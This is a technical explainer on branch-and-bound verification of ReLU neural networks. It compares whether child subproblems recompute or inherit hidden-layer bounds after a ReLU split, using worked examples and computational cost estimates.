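# Recomputing hidden-layer bounds after ReLU splits in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

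## ReLU networks, hidden-layer bounds and branch-and-bound

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given region. When a branch-and-bound verifier cannot prove the requirement in one step, it divides the problem into smaller subproblems and tries again on each. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers as combining this case splitting with the computation of bounds, which are proven limits on the values that neurons can take.

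Every subproblem needs bounds on the network's hidden neurons. The verifier can recompute these bounds each time or reuse those from before the split. Recomputing gives tighter bounds, which make each subproblem easier to resolve, but reusing the old ones saves computation, so the verifier gets through more subproblems in the same time. Some verifiers recompute the bounds, some reuse them, and others take an intermediate approach.

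### The verification problem

An image classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies a picture x₀ as an eight, and let every pixel change by at most ε. The possible pictures form a box around x₀. The classifier is robust on that box if the score for "eight" stays above every other score. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, express this by requiring the smallest margin between the true class and any other to be positive. For one rival class, say "two", let f(x) be the score for "eight" minus the score for "two". The verifier must prove that the minimum of f(x) over the box is greater than 0.

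Other requirements can be put in the same form. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) handle a linear inequality on the output by adding a layer that computes the difference between its two sides. The sign of the new network's minimum then determines whether the inequality holds for every allowed input.

Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which a standard gradient-based attack of 200 steps with 10 random restarts found no counterexample, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two.

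Finding the exact minimum of f is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so in practice the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute an output bound, a number that is provably at or below the minimum. A positive output bound proves the property, while a negative one means either that a counterexample exists or that the bound is too loose.

### Why every hidden neuron needs bounds

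A ReLU takes a number z and returns max(0, z). In its active phase (z at least 0) it returns z unchanged, and in its inactive phase (z at most 0) it returns 0. Each phase is linear and easy to reason about on its own, but reasoning about the whole box is harder because the phase can change from one input to another.

Hidden-layer bounds, which many papers call intermediate or pre-activation bounds, are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value z entering each hidden ReLU. Over the whole box, the neuron is active if l is at least 0 and inactive if u is at most 0. Either way it is stable, and the verifier can treat it as exactly linear. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable and its phase is undecided.

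For unstable neurons the verifier substitutes a linear relaxation, a set of linear limits that enclose the ReLU. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three of them. The output is at least 0, it is at least z, and it is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three sides form a triangle, so this is usually called the triangle relaxation. Only the upper side depends on l and u, and its error grows as the bounds widen. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the line's value is −ul/(u − l). Bounds of −4 and 4 give an error of 2, and bounds of −8 and 8 give an error of 4.

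A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how such an error affects a proof. The network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons with input values a = x₁ + x₂ and b = −x₁ − x₂, and output y = −ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). The property to prove is y > −5, which is the same as f > 0 for f = y + 5. Both a and b range from −4 to 4, so both neurons are unstable. The upper side of the triangle gives ReLU(a) ≤ (a + 4)/2 and ReLU(b) ≤ (b + 4)/2. Since b = −a, the two variables cancel when these bounds are added, which gives y ≥ −4 and f ≥ 1, so the property holds.

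Now suppose the verifier had only the bounds −8 and 8 for both neurons, which are still correct but wider than necessary. The same calculation gives y ≥ −8 and f ≥ −3, so the proof fails even though the network and the property have not changed.

In a deeper network, the looseness accumulates. The bounds for the second hidden layer depend on the relaxation of the first, those for the third depend on the relaxations of both, and so on. Salman and colleagues name this as one of the main sources of looseness, because each layer adds its own gap and a loose early bound makes all the later ones looser.

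### Three ways to compute bounds

Interval propagation is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, working forward through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases c have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wμ + c and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method applies max(0, ·) to both bounds. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Its weakness is that it treats neurons as if they varied independently. In the toy network, it treats ReLU(a) = ReLU(b) = 4 as possible, although b = −a rules this out, so it gives f ≥ −3 even with the best possible bounds on a and b.

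Back-substitution keeps track of such dependencies. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It starts at the output, where f is a linear expression in the last layer of ReLU outputs, and works backwards:

1. Replace each unstable ReLU by a single linear limit. If its coefficient in the expression is negative, use the upper side of the triangle; if it is positive, use a lower limit αz, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. Stable ReLUs need no approximation.
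2. Write each z in terms of the ReLU outputs one layer further back, using the weights and biases.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of x that never exceeds f on the box. Its minimum over the box is its value at the centre x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. To obtain l and u for a hidden neuron, the verifier treats that neuron as the output of a shortened network and runs the same procedure. It starts with the earliest layers because the bounds for later layers depend on theirs. The number of steps back to the input rises with each layer, so the total computation grows with the square of the depth. This is still modest by the standards of the field; Zhang and colleagues certified a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

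The choice of α can change the bound considerably. Take ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) in the toy network, whose true minimum is 0. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower limit is a, which can fall to −4. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is 0. Zhang and colleagues pick each neuron's slope from its l and u, and report bounds up to 26% better than an earlier method that gave the lower limit the same slope as the upper one. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust α by gradient steps on a graphics processor (GPU). Every α between 0 and 1 yields a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any moment without invalidating the proof.

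The third method uses a linear-programming solver, a general tool for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The solver minimises f subject to the input box, the equations of the linear layers and all three sides of each triangle. It keeps both lower sides of each triangle, whereas back-substitution must use a single lower line. But Xu and colleagues find that gradient-optimised back-substitution is ten to a hundred times faster than the solver.

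For fixed hidden-layer bounds, back-substitution cannot give a tighter output bound than the linear program, and with the best α the two bounds are equal. But the linear program needs l and u as constants, since making them variables would make it nonlinear. In back-substitution, the hidden-layer bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so adjusting α can tighten them along with the output bound. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program initially gave a much tighter bound than back-substitution with rule-of-thumb slopes, but optimising α soon made the back-substitution bound tighter. A new linear program built on the improved hidden-layer bounds then gave only a slightly tighter bound. Better hidden-layer bounds therefore made more difference in this example than a better solver at the output.

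A verifier can also use linear programs to bound the hidden neurons. Ehlers starts from interval bounds, minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn, and rebuilds the triangles from the results, repeating this if necessary. This is slow, since each linear program took around ten seconds in the networks that Salman and colleagues examined. Most verifiers therefore compromise between speed and tightness. Lu and Kumar (2019) explain in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that rough estimates are usually enough for the many hidden neurons, but the output bound is worth computing more tightly because it determines whether a subproblem needs further splitting.

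Even solving linear programs for every neuron gives results well short of exact. Salman and colleagues did this for a small classifier of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that had been trained to resist attack. At a pixel change of 0.1, they could not certify 61.6% of the test images, compared with 71.3% for a faster method with slopes set by rule. An exact solver given an hour per image put the true share of non-robust images between 16% and 34%. Much of the remaining gap comes from the triangle relaxations, and to remove a triangle the verifier has to fix the phase of its ReLU.

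### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch-and-bound fixes phases one at a time. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, called the root. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Bound: take a subproblem from the list and compute its output bound.
2. Prune: discard the subproblem if the output bound is positive, or if its constraints contradict each other so that no input satisfies them.
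3. Choose: otherwise, select one of the unstable ReLUs.
4. Split: replace the subproblem, now a parent, by two children. One carries the split constraint z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0.

In each child, the chosen ReLU is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier also evaluates f at actual inputs. If f is 0 or less at any of them, that input is a counterexample, and the search stops and reports that the property is false. If the list runs empty, the property is true.

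Verifying the toy network with the loose bounds of −8 and 8 takes two rounds of splitting. At the root, the output bound is −3. Splitting the neuron with input a yields two children, each with an output bound of −1, so the verifier can't prune either. Splitting the neuron with input b in both children yields four more subproblems, with output bounds of 1, 5, 1 and 5, and the verifier prunes them all. The proof takes seven subproblems, counting the root.

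Splitting the input box is an alternative to splitting ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues found it highly effective for small networks with few inputs, but an image has thousands of input values. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the growth in input dimensions as the reason to split hidden neurons instead. The choice of ReLU matters, since a poor split can leave both child subproblems almost as hard as the parent. Trying every candidate before each split would give good choices, but Lu and Kumar call it computationally prohibitive, and verifiers rely on quick scores.

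The search must end because a network has finitely many ReLUs and each split fixes the phase of one more. N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N combinations of phases, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, but neurons that the bounds show to be stable need no split. Once all phases are fixed, f is linear on the part of the box that satisfies the split constraints, so a single linear program finds its exact minimum or shows that the part is empty. If the minimum is positive, the verifier prunes the subproblem. If not, the minimising input is a genuine counterexample, because no approximation remains. A verifier that always reaches one answer or the other, given enough time, is called complete.

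This guarantee holds only if the solver uses the split constraints, and plain back-substitution does not use them. In the toy network, ReLU(a) + 1 is never less than 1. In the child with a ≥ 0, the expression becomes a + 1, but back-substitution minimises it over the whole box, including inputs where a is negative. It returns −3, and no ReLU is left to split. Xu and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with such bounds alone is incomplete. They therefore call a linear-programming solver when the bounds stop improving or when no unstable neurons remain. Back-substitution can also include the constraints directly through multipliers β ≥ 0, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes.

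### What a child takes from its parent

A verifier can create more subproblems and still finish sooner. On the easier properties of a standard benchmark network for small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues' verifier needed 2,589 branches on average and took 12 seconds, while an earlier verifier that used linear programs needed 585 branches and took 522 seconds. Their verifier was faster because its bounds were quick to compute and it processed many subproblems at once on a GPU.

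The same arithmetic applies to a child's hidden-layer bounds. The child covers only some of its parent's inputs, so the parent's bounds remain correct for it. The child can therefore inherit them and change only those of the neuron just split, but the inherited bounds may be wider than necessary. In the toy network, a ≥ 0 implies b ≤ 0. A linear program that includes the split constraint would derive this bound, which would make the second neuron stable and raise the child's output bound from −1 to 1. The same is true of the other child, so the proof would need three subproblems instead of seven.

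Lu and Kumar describe verifiers that update the hidden-layer bounds in each new subproblem after a split. Six years later, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations instead compute these bounds once, at the start, and then concentrate on bounding the output, because updating the bounds of all the hidden neurons takes too much computation. They add that loose hidden-layer bounds lead to deeper branching and longer verification times. Whether a child subproblem should recompute these bounds or inherit its parent's therefore depends on how much a split can narrow them and how many other subproblems the verifier could process in the time recomputation takes.

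## What one ReLU split changes in the rest of the network

A ReLU split makes that ReLU linear in each child subproblem and excludes the inputs that violate the child's split constraint.

Fixing the ReLU's phase can narrow the ranges of neurons only in later layers, because the ReLU's output feeds only into those layers. Excluding the inputs that put the ReLU in the other phase can narrow the range of any other hidden neuron, since every neuron's value is a function of x. Verifiers differ in how much they use these two effects.

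### Four policies for a child's hidden-layer bounds

After a split, a verifier can do one of the following:

1. Inherit everything. The verifier keeps the parent's l and u for all hidden neurons, even the one it has just split, and records the new phase separately.
2. Update only the split neuron. It sets u to 0 in the child with z ≤ 0, or l to 0 in the child with z ≥ 0, and inherits the rest.
3. Recompute without the constraint. It treats the split ReLU as linear and reruns a bounding method for the later layers, but still lets x range over the whole input box.
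4. Recompute with the constraint. It reruns the bounding method and admits only inputs that satisfy the split constraint.

Back-substitution gives the same output bound whether the verifier inherits every bound from before the split or updates only the split neuron's bounds. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) assign a neuron slope 1 if its lower bound l is at least 0 or if the verifier has split it to its active side, so after a split the relaxation no longer depends on the neuron's old bounds. The update does affect calculations that use the bounds directly, such as interval propagation.

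Bunel and colleagues' verifier BaBSR sets the split neuron's bound to 0, then updates the other bounds with the better of interval propagation and a fast backward pass. The backward pass minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split constraint. Their verifier reluBaB instead solves linear programs that include the constraint. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) enforces the constraint during back-substitution by adding a multiple β of the split neuron's input to the linear expression as it passes that neuron.

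How a verifier bounds hidden neurons after a split is separate from how it bounds the output f. It can inherit all its hidden-layer bounds and still enforce the split constraints when it bounds f.

### A worked example

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The values entering the ReLUs are

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ in the first layer,

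c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) and d = ReLU(a) in the second.

Here b varies independently of a, whereas in the toy network of the previous section b was equal to −a. The output is f = ReLU(d) − ReLU(c) + 0.5, and the property is f > 0. The property holds because c never exceeds ReLU(a), so ReLU(c) is at most ReLU(d) and f is at least 0.5, with equality at x₁ = x₂ = 0.

At the root, a and b both range from −2 to 2, and so does c. The value d lies between 0 and 2, so that neuron is stable and ReLU(d) = ReLU(a). The upper side of c's triangle gives ReLU(c) ≤ (c + 2)/2, and substituting this into f yields

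f ≥ ReLU(a)/2 + ReLU(b)/2 − 0.5.

Neither ReLU can be negative, so the output bound is −0.5 and the verifier has to split. This bound is 1 below the true minimum, and the whole gap comes from the triangle relaxation for c.

Suppose the verifier splits the neuron with input a. In the child with a ≤ 0, ReLU(a) is 0 and c = −ReLU(b), which cannot be positive. If the verifier inherits the bounds −2 and 2 for c, it keeps the old triangle relaxation, and the lower bound on f is still −0.5. If it recomputes them, it gets −2 and 0, so the neuron with input c is inactive. Then f equals 0.5 throughout the child, and the verifier prunes the child.

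Setting ReLU(a) to 0 is enough to produce this gain, even without the split constraint, when x still ranges over the whole box. The gain does depend on the slope that back-substitution uses for b. The upper limit on c is 0 with slope 0, but with slope 1 it is −b, which can reach 2, so the gain disappears. CROWN's rule, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) state it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, picks slope 1 whenever u ≥ −l, as it is for b. A verifier using that rule would need to optimise α or also run interval propagation to find that c is inactive.

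Recomputing does not help in the child with a ≥ 0. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy the constraint, and c is 2 at one and −2 at the other, so no method can narrow c's range, and the output bound stays at −0.5.

### Keeping the better of the old and new bounds

Recomputing without the constraint makes the bounds in this child worse. The verifier replaces ReLU(a) by a, which is correct for every input in the child, but then minimises over the whole box, where a can fall to −2. Back-substitution gives

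c ≥ a − (b + 2)/2,

and the right-hand side is −3 at x₁ = x₂ = −1. That input has a = −2 and does not belong to the child. The range of c has grown from [−2, 2] to [−3, 2].

The output bound also gets looser in the same way. Even with the inherited bounds for c, the verifier now has f ≥ a/2 + ReLU(b)/2 − 0.5, and the minimum is −1.5 if it ignores the constraint. With the looser bounds for c, the minimum is −1.9. The child's computed bound is lower than the root's, even though the child contains fewer inputs.

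| Policy | Range of c if a ≤ 0 | Output bound | Range of c if a ≥ 0 | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit everything, or update only a | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 |
| Recompute and ignore the constraint throughout | −2 to 0 | 0.5 | −3 to 2 | −1.9 |
| Recompute and enforce the constraint | −2 to 0 | 0.5 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 |

This happens because the verifier can no longer choose α. At the root, it could bound ReLU(a) from below by αa for any α between 0 and 1, and any α up to 0.5 gave the best lower limit on c. In the child, the bound is a itself, so the slope is fixed at 1. Enforcing the constraint restores the choice, because subtracting βa leaves (1 − β)a, which covers the same slopes for β between 0 and 1.

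A verifier can avoid the loss without enforcing anything. The parent's bounds and the newly computed ones are both valid for the child, so the verifier can keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each neuron. It can do the same for the output bound. This takes one comparison per bound and, in the child with a ≥ 0, restores −2 as the lower limit on c and −0.5 as the output bound.

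Keeping the better of the bounds from two methods within the child, as BaBSR does, can have a similar effect. Once the verifier sets a's lower bound to 0, interval propagation puts ReLU(a) between 0 and 2 and c between −2 and 2. This works here because the root's bounds on c were no better than interval bounds. If the parent's bounds came from a tighter method, only comparing the child's bounds with them would be certain to preserve them.

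### What tighter bounds are worth

Narrower bounds tighten a neuron's triangle even when the neuron remains unstable. For example, if recomputation changes the bounds from −2 and 2 to −2 and 1, the error of the triangle's upper side at z = 0 falls from 1 to 2/3. This helps tighten the bounds in later layers.

Bunel and colleagues measured the effect of rebuilding the relaxations as the input region shrinks, a setting related to ReLU splitting. They repeatedly shrank a region around the point where the network's output is smallest and computed the output bound by linear programming at each size. Rebuilding the triangles from new hidden-layer bounds gave tighter output bounds than keeping the old triangles and changing only the input limits. The difference was greater for a deep aircraft collision-avoidance network than for a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions. The experiment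 probably overstates the benefit for ReLU splits, since a smaller input region usually narrows the bounds in every layer at once, while a single split constraint may leave most of them unchanged.

A larger gain comes when a neuron becomes stable, as c did in the child with a ≤ 0. If k unstable neurons remain in a subproblem, the tree below it can contain up to 2^k − 1 further splits, so making one more neuron stable roughly halves that maximum. *Learning to Split* uses this maximum to measure how much work a split has saved. The phases already fixed can also determine the phases of other neurons, which Ehlers compares to unit propagation in Boolean satisfiability solvers, where one assignment can force others without branching.

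Out-of-date bounds can also lead the verifier to choose an unnecessary split. In the child with a ≤ 0, the inherited bounds still mark c as unstable, so the verifier may split it. The new child with c ≤ 0 then contains the same inputs as its parent, and the one with c ≥ 0 contains only inputs where c = 0, which the first also contains. The split therefore only removes a triangle that recomputing the bounds would have removed anyway.

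Recomputation can also reveal that a combination of phases is impossible. Zhou and colleagues work through a network with x₁ between −1 and 2, x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons with input values

p = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and q = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

At the root, p ranges from −2 to 22 and q from −13 to 5, so both are unstable. The constraint p ≤ 0 requires x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. This limits x₁ to at most 1, because x₂ is at most 1, and it also requires x₂ to be at least 5/7. On the remaining inputs, q is at most −3. No input therefore satisfies both p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, but a verifier that still uses the root range for q can't rule out that subproblem from the range and may create it.

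A contradiction of this kind rules out every subproblem that shares the two phases. Ehlers tests a partial assignment of phases with a linear program and, if the program has no solution, discards every completion of that assignment. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* likewise describes bound propagation as a way to analyse whether a partial assignment is feasible. But bound propagation can detect such a conflict only if it includes the split constraints. Wang and colleagues point out that without them it misses many empty subproblems, which the search then continues to split.

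The example from Zhou and colleagues also shows that enforcing the split constraint only at the output can give a much looser bound than recomputation. The property there is ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) ≥ 0. In the child with p ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the property holds. Suppose the verifier keeps the old triangle for q, whose upper side is 5(q + 13)/18. Enforcing the constraint limits q to at most −3, but the triangle still allows ReLU(q) to reach 25/9, which gives a lower bound of about −2.8 on the output. The linear program's constraints imply that q is negative, but the triangle still uses the old upper bound of 5.

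### Effects on the same layer and earlier layers

The neurons with inputs p and q are in the same layer and neither feeds into the other, so fixing only the output of one gives no information about the other. They are related through the inputs they share, and a method can detect this relationship only if it enforces the split constraint.

Several verifiers nevertheless update only the later layers. De Palma and colleagues say a split may affect the bounds of all layers after it. Ferrari and colleagues state that the bounds up to and including the split layer remain unchanged, so their verifier does not recompute them. This is true for the usual back-substitution, which passes only through the layers before the neuron it bounds and can enforce only the constraints in those layers. Wang and colleagues define their hidden-layer bounds this way. The true ranges of neurons in the split layer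 or earlier can still shrink, as the range of q did.

The worked network has an example that runs backwards by a whole layer. Suppose the verifier splits the neuron with input c and considers the child with c ≥ 0. Since ReLU(a) ≤ (a + 2)/2 and ReLU(b) ≥ b, c is never more than (a + 2)/2 − b. Every input in the child must therefore satisfy

(a + 2)/2 − b ≥ 0, or x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 2.

This is a linear constraint on the inputs. When x₁ = 1, it requires x₂ ≥ −1/3, so b = x₁ − x₂ is at most 4/3. The upper bound on b was 2 at the root, so the split on c has tightened the bound on a neuron in the previous layer.

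The true maximum of b in this child is 1. The calculation gives 4/3 because it replaces c with a relaxation, which admits some inputs outside the child. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the split constraint is already linear in x, so it needs no relaxation. A constraint from a deep layer must pass through the relaxations of all the earlier layers, so it may restrict the inputs less.

Splitting one neuron sometimes leaves the range of another unchanged. In the worked network, a ≤ 0 leaves the range of b at −2 to 2, because b reaches its extremes at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both points satisfy the constraint. Likewise, b ≤ 0 leaves the range of a at −2 to 2. Wang and colleagues introduce their method with the same pair of neurons. They note that bound propagation gives −2 and 2 for x + y and cannot take account of the constraint x − y ≥ 0, but in that example the constraint would not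 change the range of x + y. It becomes useful when the verifier bounds a quantity that depends on both neurons, such as the output of the worked network.

Bunel and colleagues argue that splitting the input box has an advantage over splitting a ReLU. Tighter limits on the inputs make it easy to compute tighter bounds for every layer, while a ReLU split may not make this easy for the layers before it.

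### How the choice of split affects the gain

The size of the search tree depends on the order of the splits as well as on whether the verifier inherits or recomputes bounds. If it splits a first and inherits bounds, both children have an output bound of −0.5, so it must split c in each of them. All four new subproblems have an output bound of 0.5, and the proof takes seven subproblems, including the root. If the verifier recomputes bounds instead, it prunes the child with a ≤ 0 immediately and splits c only in the other child, so the proof takes five subproblems.

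Recomputation saves less if the verifier ignores the split constraints. The verifier still prunes the child with a ≤ 0. In the subproblem with a ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0, however, the output is a + 0.5, and back-substitution minimises this over the whole box, which gives a lower bound of −1.5. Keeping the parent's bound raises this only to −0.5. The verifier may then split b, which has no effect because f no longer depends on b. The tree then has seven subproblems, two of which still need a linear program that includes the split constraints.

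Splitting c first makes all of this unnecessary. In the child with c ≤ 0, ReLU(c) is 0 and f = ReLU(a) + 0.5. In the child with c ≥ 0, the two occurrences of ReLU(a) cancel and f = ReLU(b) + 0.5. Both children have an output bound of 0.5 even without the split constraints, so the proof takes three subproblems whether the verifier inherits or recomputes hidden-layer bounds.

The order matters so much because the triangle for c caused the whole gap at the root. Splitting c removes that triangle directly. Splitting a can affect it only through the bounds on c, so it helps only if the verifier recomputes those bounds. A well-chosen split can therefore replace recomputation.

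A verifier can find the better order without trying both. BaBSR scores each unstable neuron by an estimate of how much splitting it would raise the output bound. The hidden neurons in the worked network have no biases, so the score reduces to the error of the triangle's upper side at 0, times that side's weight in the output bound. The score is 1 for c and 0 for a and b, because the bound on f uses the upper side only for c, so BaBSR would split c first. reluBaB, which recomputes all its hidden-layer bounds, always splits the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. It would start with a, and without the recomputation it would need two more subproblems.

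In a larger network, the gap is usually spread over many triangles, and no single split removes it. Recomputing the bounds after a split can tighten several of these triangles. The branching scores also depend on l and u, so a verifier that never updates its bounds chooses later splits using outdated ones.

An example in *Learning to Split* shows that the order of splits and the use of constraints are closely connected. The network has x₁ between −1 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 1, hidden neurons with inputs r = 2x₁ and s = x₁ − x₂, and output y = −ReLU(r) + ReLU(s). The verifier must determine whether y can be −0.5 or lower. If it splits r first, the child with r ≤ 0 has x₁ ≤ 0 and therefore s ≤ 0, so y is 0 throughout and the verifier prunes the child. According to the paper, splitting s first instead leaves the phase of r undecided in both children.

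That is true only in the child with s ≤ 0. In the other child, s ≥ 0, so x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and r cannot be negative. A verifier that uses the split constraint to recompute bounds for other neurons in the same layer finds that r is active. All the phases are then fixed and y = −x₁ − x₂, so one linear program finds the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = −2. A verifier that recomputes bounds only in later layers, or inherits them all from the parent, still treats r as unstable and may split it before finding the counterexample.

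## What recomputation costs and when it pays

A verifier that inherits its hidden-layer bounds computes only one new bound in each child subproblem, the output bound. If it recomputes them after a split in the first hidden layer, it also needs a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the later hidden layers. De Palma and colleagues say this adds thousands of bounds per subproblem for a medium-sized convolutional network, so their verifier computes hidden-layer bounds only at the root.

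### The work in one subproblem

In a fully connected network with n inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, back-substitution for one neuron carries a row of n coefficients back towards the input. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, stack the rows for all the neurons of a layer into one matrix and process them together. Replacing the ReLUs with their linear bounds only rescales the entries of this matrix, which takes n² multiplications. Going back through the preceding linear layer multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³. The count below includes only these matrix products because they dominate.

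Hidden layer k is k − 1 matrix products away from the input. The verifier goes back once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds, so the layer costs 2(k − 1)n³ multiplications. The first hidden layer costs nothing here, because its values are already linear in the input. The total for all hidden layers is

2n³(1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = L(L − 1)n³.

The number of multiplications therefore grows with the square of the depth and the cube of the width. The output bound needs only a single row of coefficients, so each of its L steps takes n² multiplications, for a total of Ln². Recomputing the hidden-layer bounds takes (L − 1)n times as many.

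In a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, computing the hidden-layer bounds takes 20 million multiplications, 400 times the 50,000 needed for the output bound. The verifier computes 800 hidden-layer bounds for every output bound, but hidden neurons are on average half as far from the input as the output is, so each bound takes about half as many multiplications.

A split in a later layer leaves fewer layers to update. If the split is in layer s, the amount of computation falls to (L(L − 1) − s(s − 1))n³.

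| Layer of the split | Multiplications for the hidden layers | Ratio to the output bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 400 |
| 2 | 18 million | 360 |
| 3 | 14 million | 280 |
| 4 | 8 million | 160 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the splits fall evenly on the five layers, the average ratio is 240. These lower figures apply only if the verifier updates just the layers after the split. A verifier that also uses the split constraint to tighten bounds on neurons in the same and earlier layers must recompute those bounds too, so its total is at least the full 20 million wherever the split falls.

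### The break-even condition

Let h be the cost of recomputing the hidden-layer bounds in one subproblem and o the cost of its output bound. A verifier that recomputes pays h + o for each subproblem, while one that inherits pays only o. Recomputation is faster overall if

(subproblems when inheriting) / (subproblems when recomputing) > 1 + h/o.

At a ratio of 400, recomputation is worthwhile only if the inheriting verifier needs more than 401 times as many subproblems as the recomputing one. In a full binary tree, where every split produces two children that both need splitting again, each extra level doubles the number of subproblems. A factor of 401 is about 8.6 levels, so recomputing the bounds has to replace about 8.6 further rounds of splitting.

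The threshold falls if the output bound takes more computation. Verifiers often optimise the slopes α for the output, and every optimisation step repeats the full backward pass, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Suppose the verifier makes 20 passes for the output and one for the hidden layers. The output bound then takes a million multiplications, the ratio is 20, and recomputation reduces the total work once it cuts the number of subproblems by more than a factor of 21, or about 4.4 levels of splitting. Optimising the hidden-layer bounds with 20 passes as well would bring the ratio back to 400.

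Recomputation can reduce the number of subproblems and still increase the total work, as it does in the worked network of the previous section. When the verifier split a first, recomputation reduced the tree from seven subproblems to five. With two layers of two neurons, an output bound takes 8 multiplications, and recomputing hidden-layer bounds after the split on a takes another 16 in each of the two children. The total is therefore 72 multiplications with recomputation and 56 with inherited bounds, not counting the root's hidden-layer bounds, which both verifiers need.

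In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, tightening the hidden-layer bounds increased total running time on one benchmark and reduced it on another. They split the input box and tightened the bounds with linear constraints, which takes much less computation than full back-substitution. On nn4sys, a benchmark from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, tightening halved the number of subproblems but made each one take 3.7 times as long on average, so the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. On another benchmark, lsnc, each subproblem took about 20 times as long, but there were 27 times fewer of them, so the total time fell from 115 to 84 seconds.

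### What the count leaves out

The figure of 400 assumes that the verifier bounds every neuron in the later layers. It needs new bounds only for the unstable ones, since tighter bounds would not change how it treats a stable neuron. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, first runs interval propagation to find the stable neurons and then back-substitutes only for the others. Müller and colleagues also recheck the bounds during back-substitution and drop a neuron's row as soon as the bounds show that the neuron is stable.

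If a tenth of the neurons in each layer are unstable, recomputing the hidden-layer bounds in the example takes only 2 million multiplications, and the ratio falls to 40. Recomputation then has to save about 5.4 levels of the tree. The number of multiplications also decreases with depth in the tree, because a neuron that is stable in a parent stays stable in all its descendants.

Convolutional layers reduce the work differently, because each neuron depends on a small window of the previous layer and most of the coefficients in its row are therefore zero. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and on 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. The window widens with each layer back, so the reduction is largest close to the neuron and shrinks towards the input. But convolutional layers also tend to have many more neurons than fully connected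 ones, which adds work.

The time that full back-substitution takes varies far more than the network's architecture alone would suggest. Müller and colleagues compared their program, which uses back-substitution for every layer, with one that uses interval propagation for the hidden layers and back-substitution only for the output. Full back-substitution took 2.4 times as long on a convolutional network of 48,000 neurons trained to be provably robust, and almost 900 times as long on one of 88,000 neurons with ordinary training. The number of unstable neurons probably explains much of this difference. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training with interval bounds, one way to make a network provably robust, leaves most neurons permanently inactive.

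Parallel hardware can reduce the time recomputation takes. A GPU can bound all the neurons in a layer at once, but it still has to process the layers in order. In the example, the four later layers need 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 sequential matrix products, and the output bound needs five. With unlimited processors, the hidden-layer bounds would therefore take twice as long as the output bound, and recomputation would be worthwhile if it saved 1.6 levels.

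A branch-and-bound verifier rarely has idle processors, however, because it can use them for other subproblems. De Palma and colleagues process subproblems in batches of 100 to 1,600. When they also update the hidden-layer bounds, a batch can require up to 45,000 bounds at a time. Once the GPU is full, computing bounds for hidden neurons takes time away from other subproblems, and the ratio moves back towards the operation count.

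Memory also limits recomputation. In the example, the output bound needs one row of 100 coefficients per subproblem, while a hidden layer needs 100 such rows, so fewer subproblems fit on the GPU at once. Lyu and colleagues report that back-substitution used more than 12 gigabytes for one small colour photograph on a convolutional network with only four layers.

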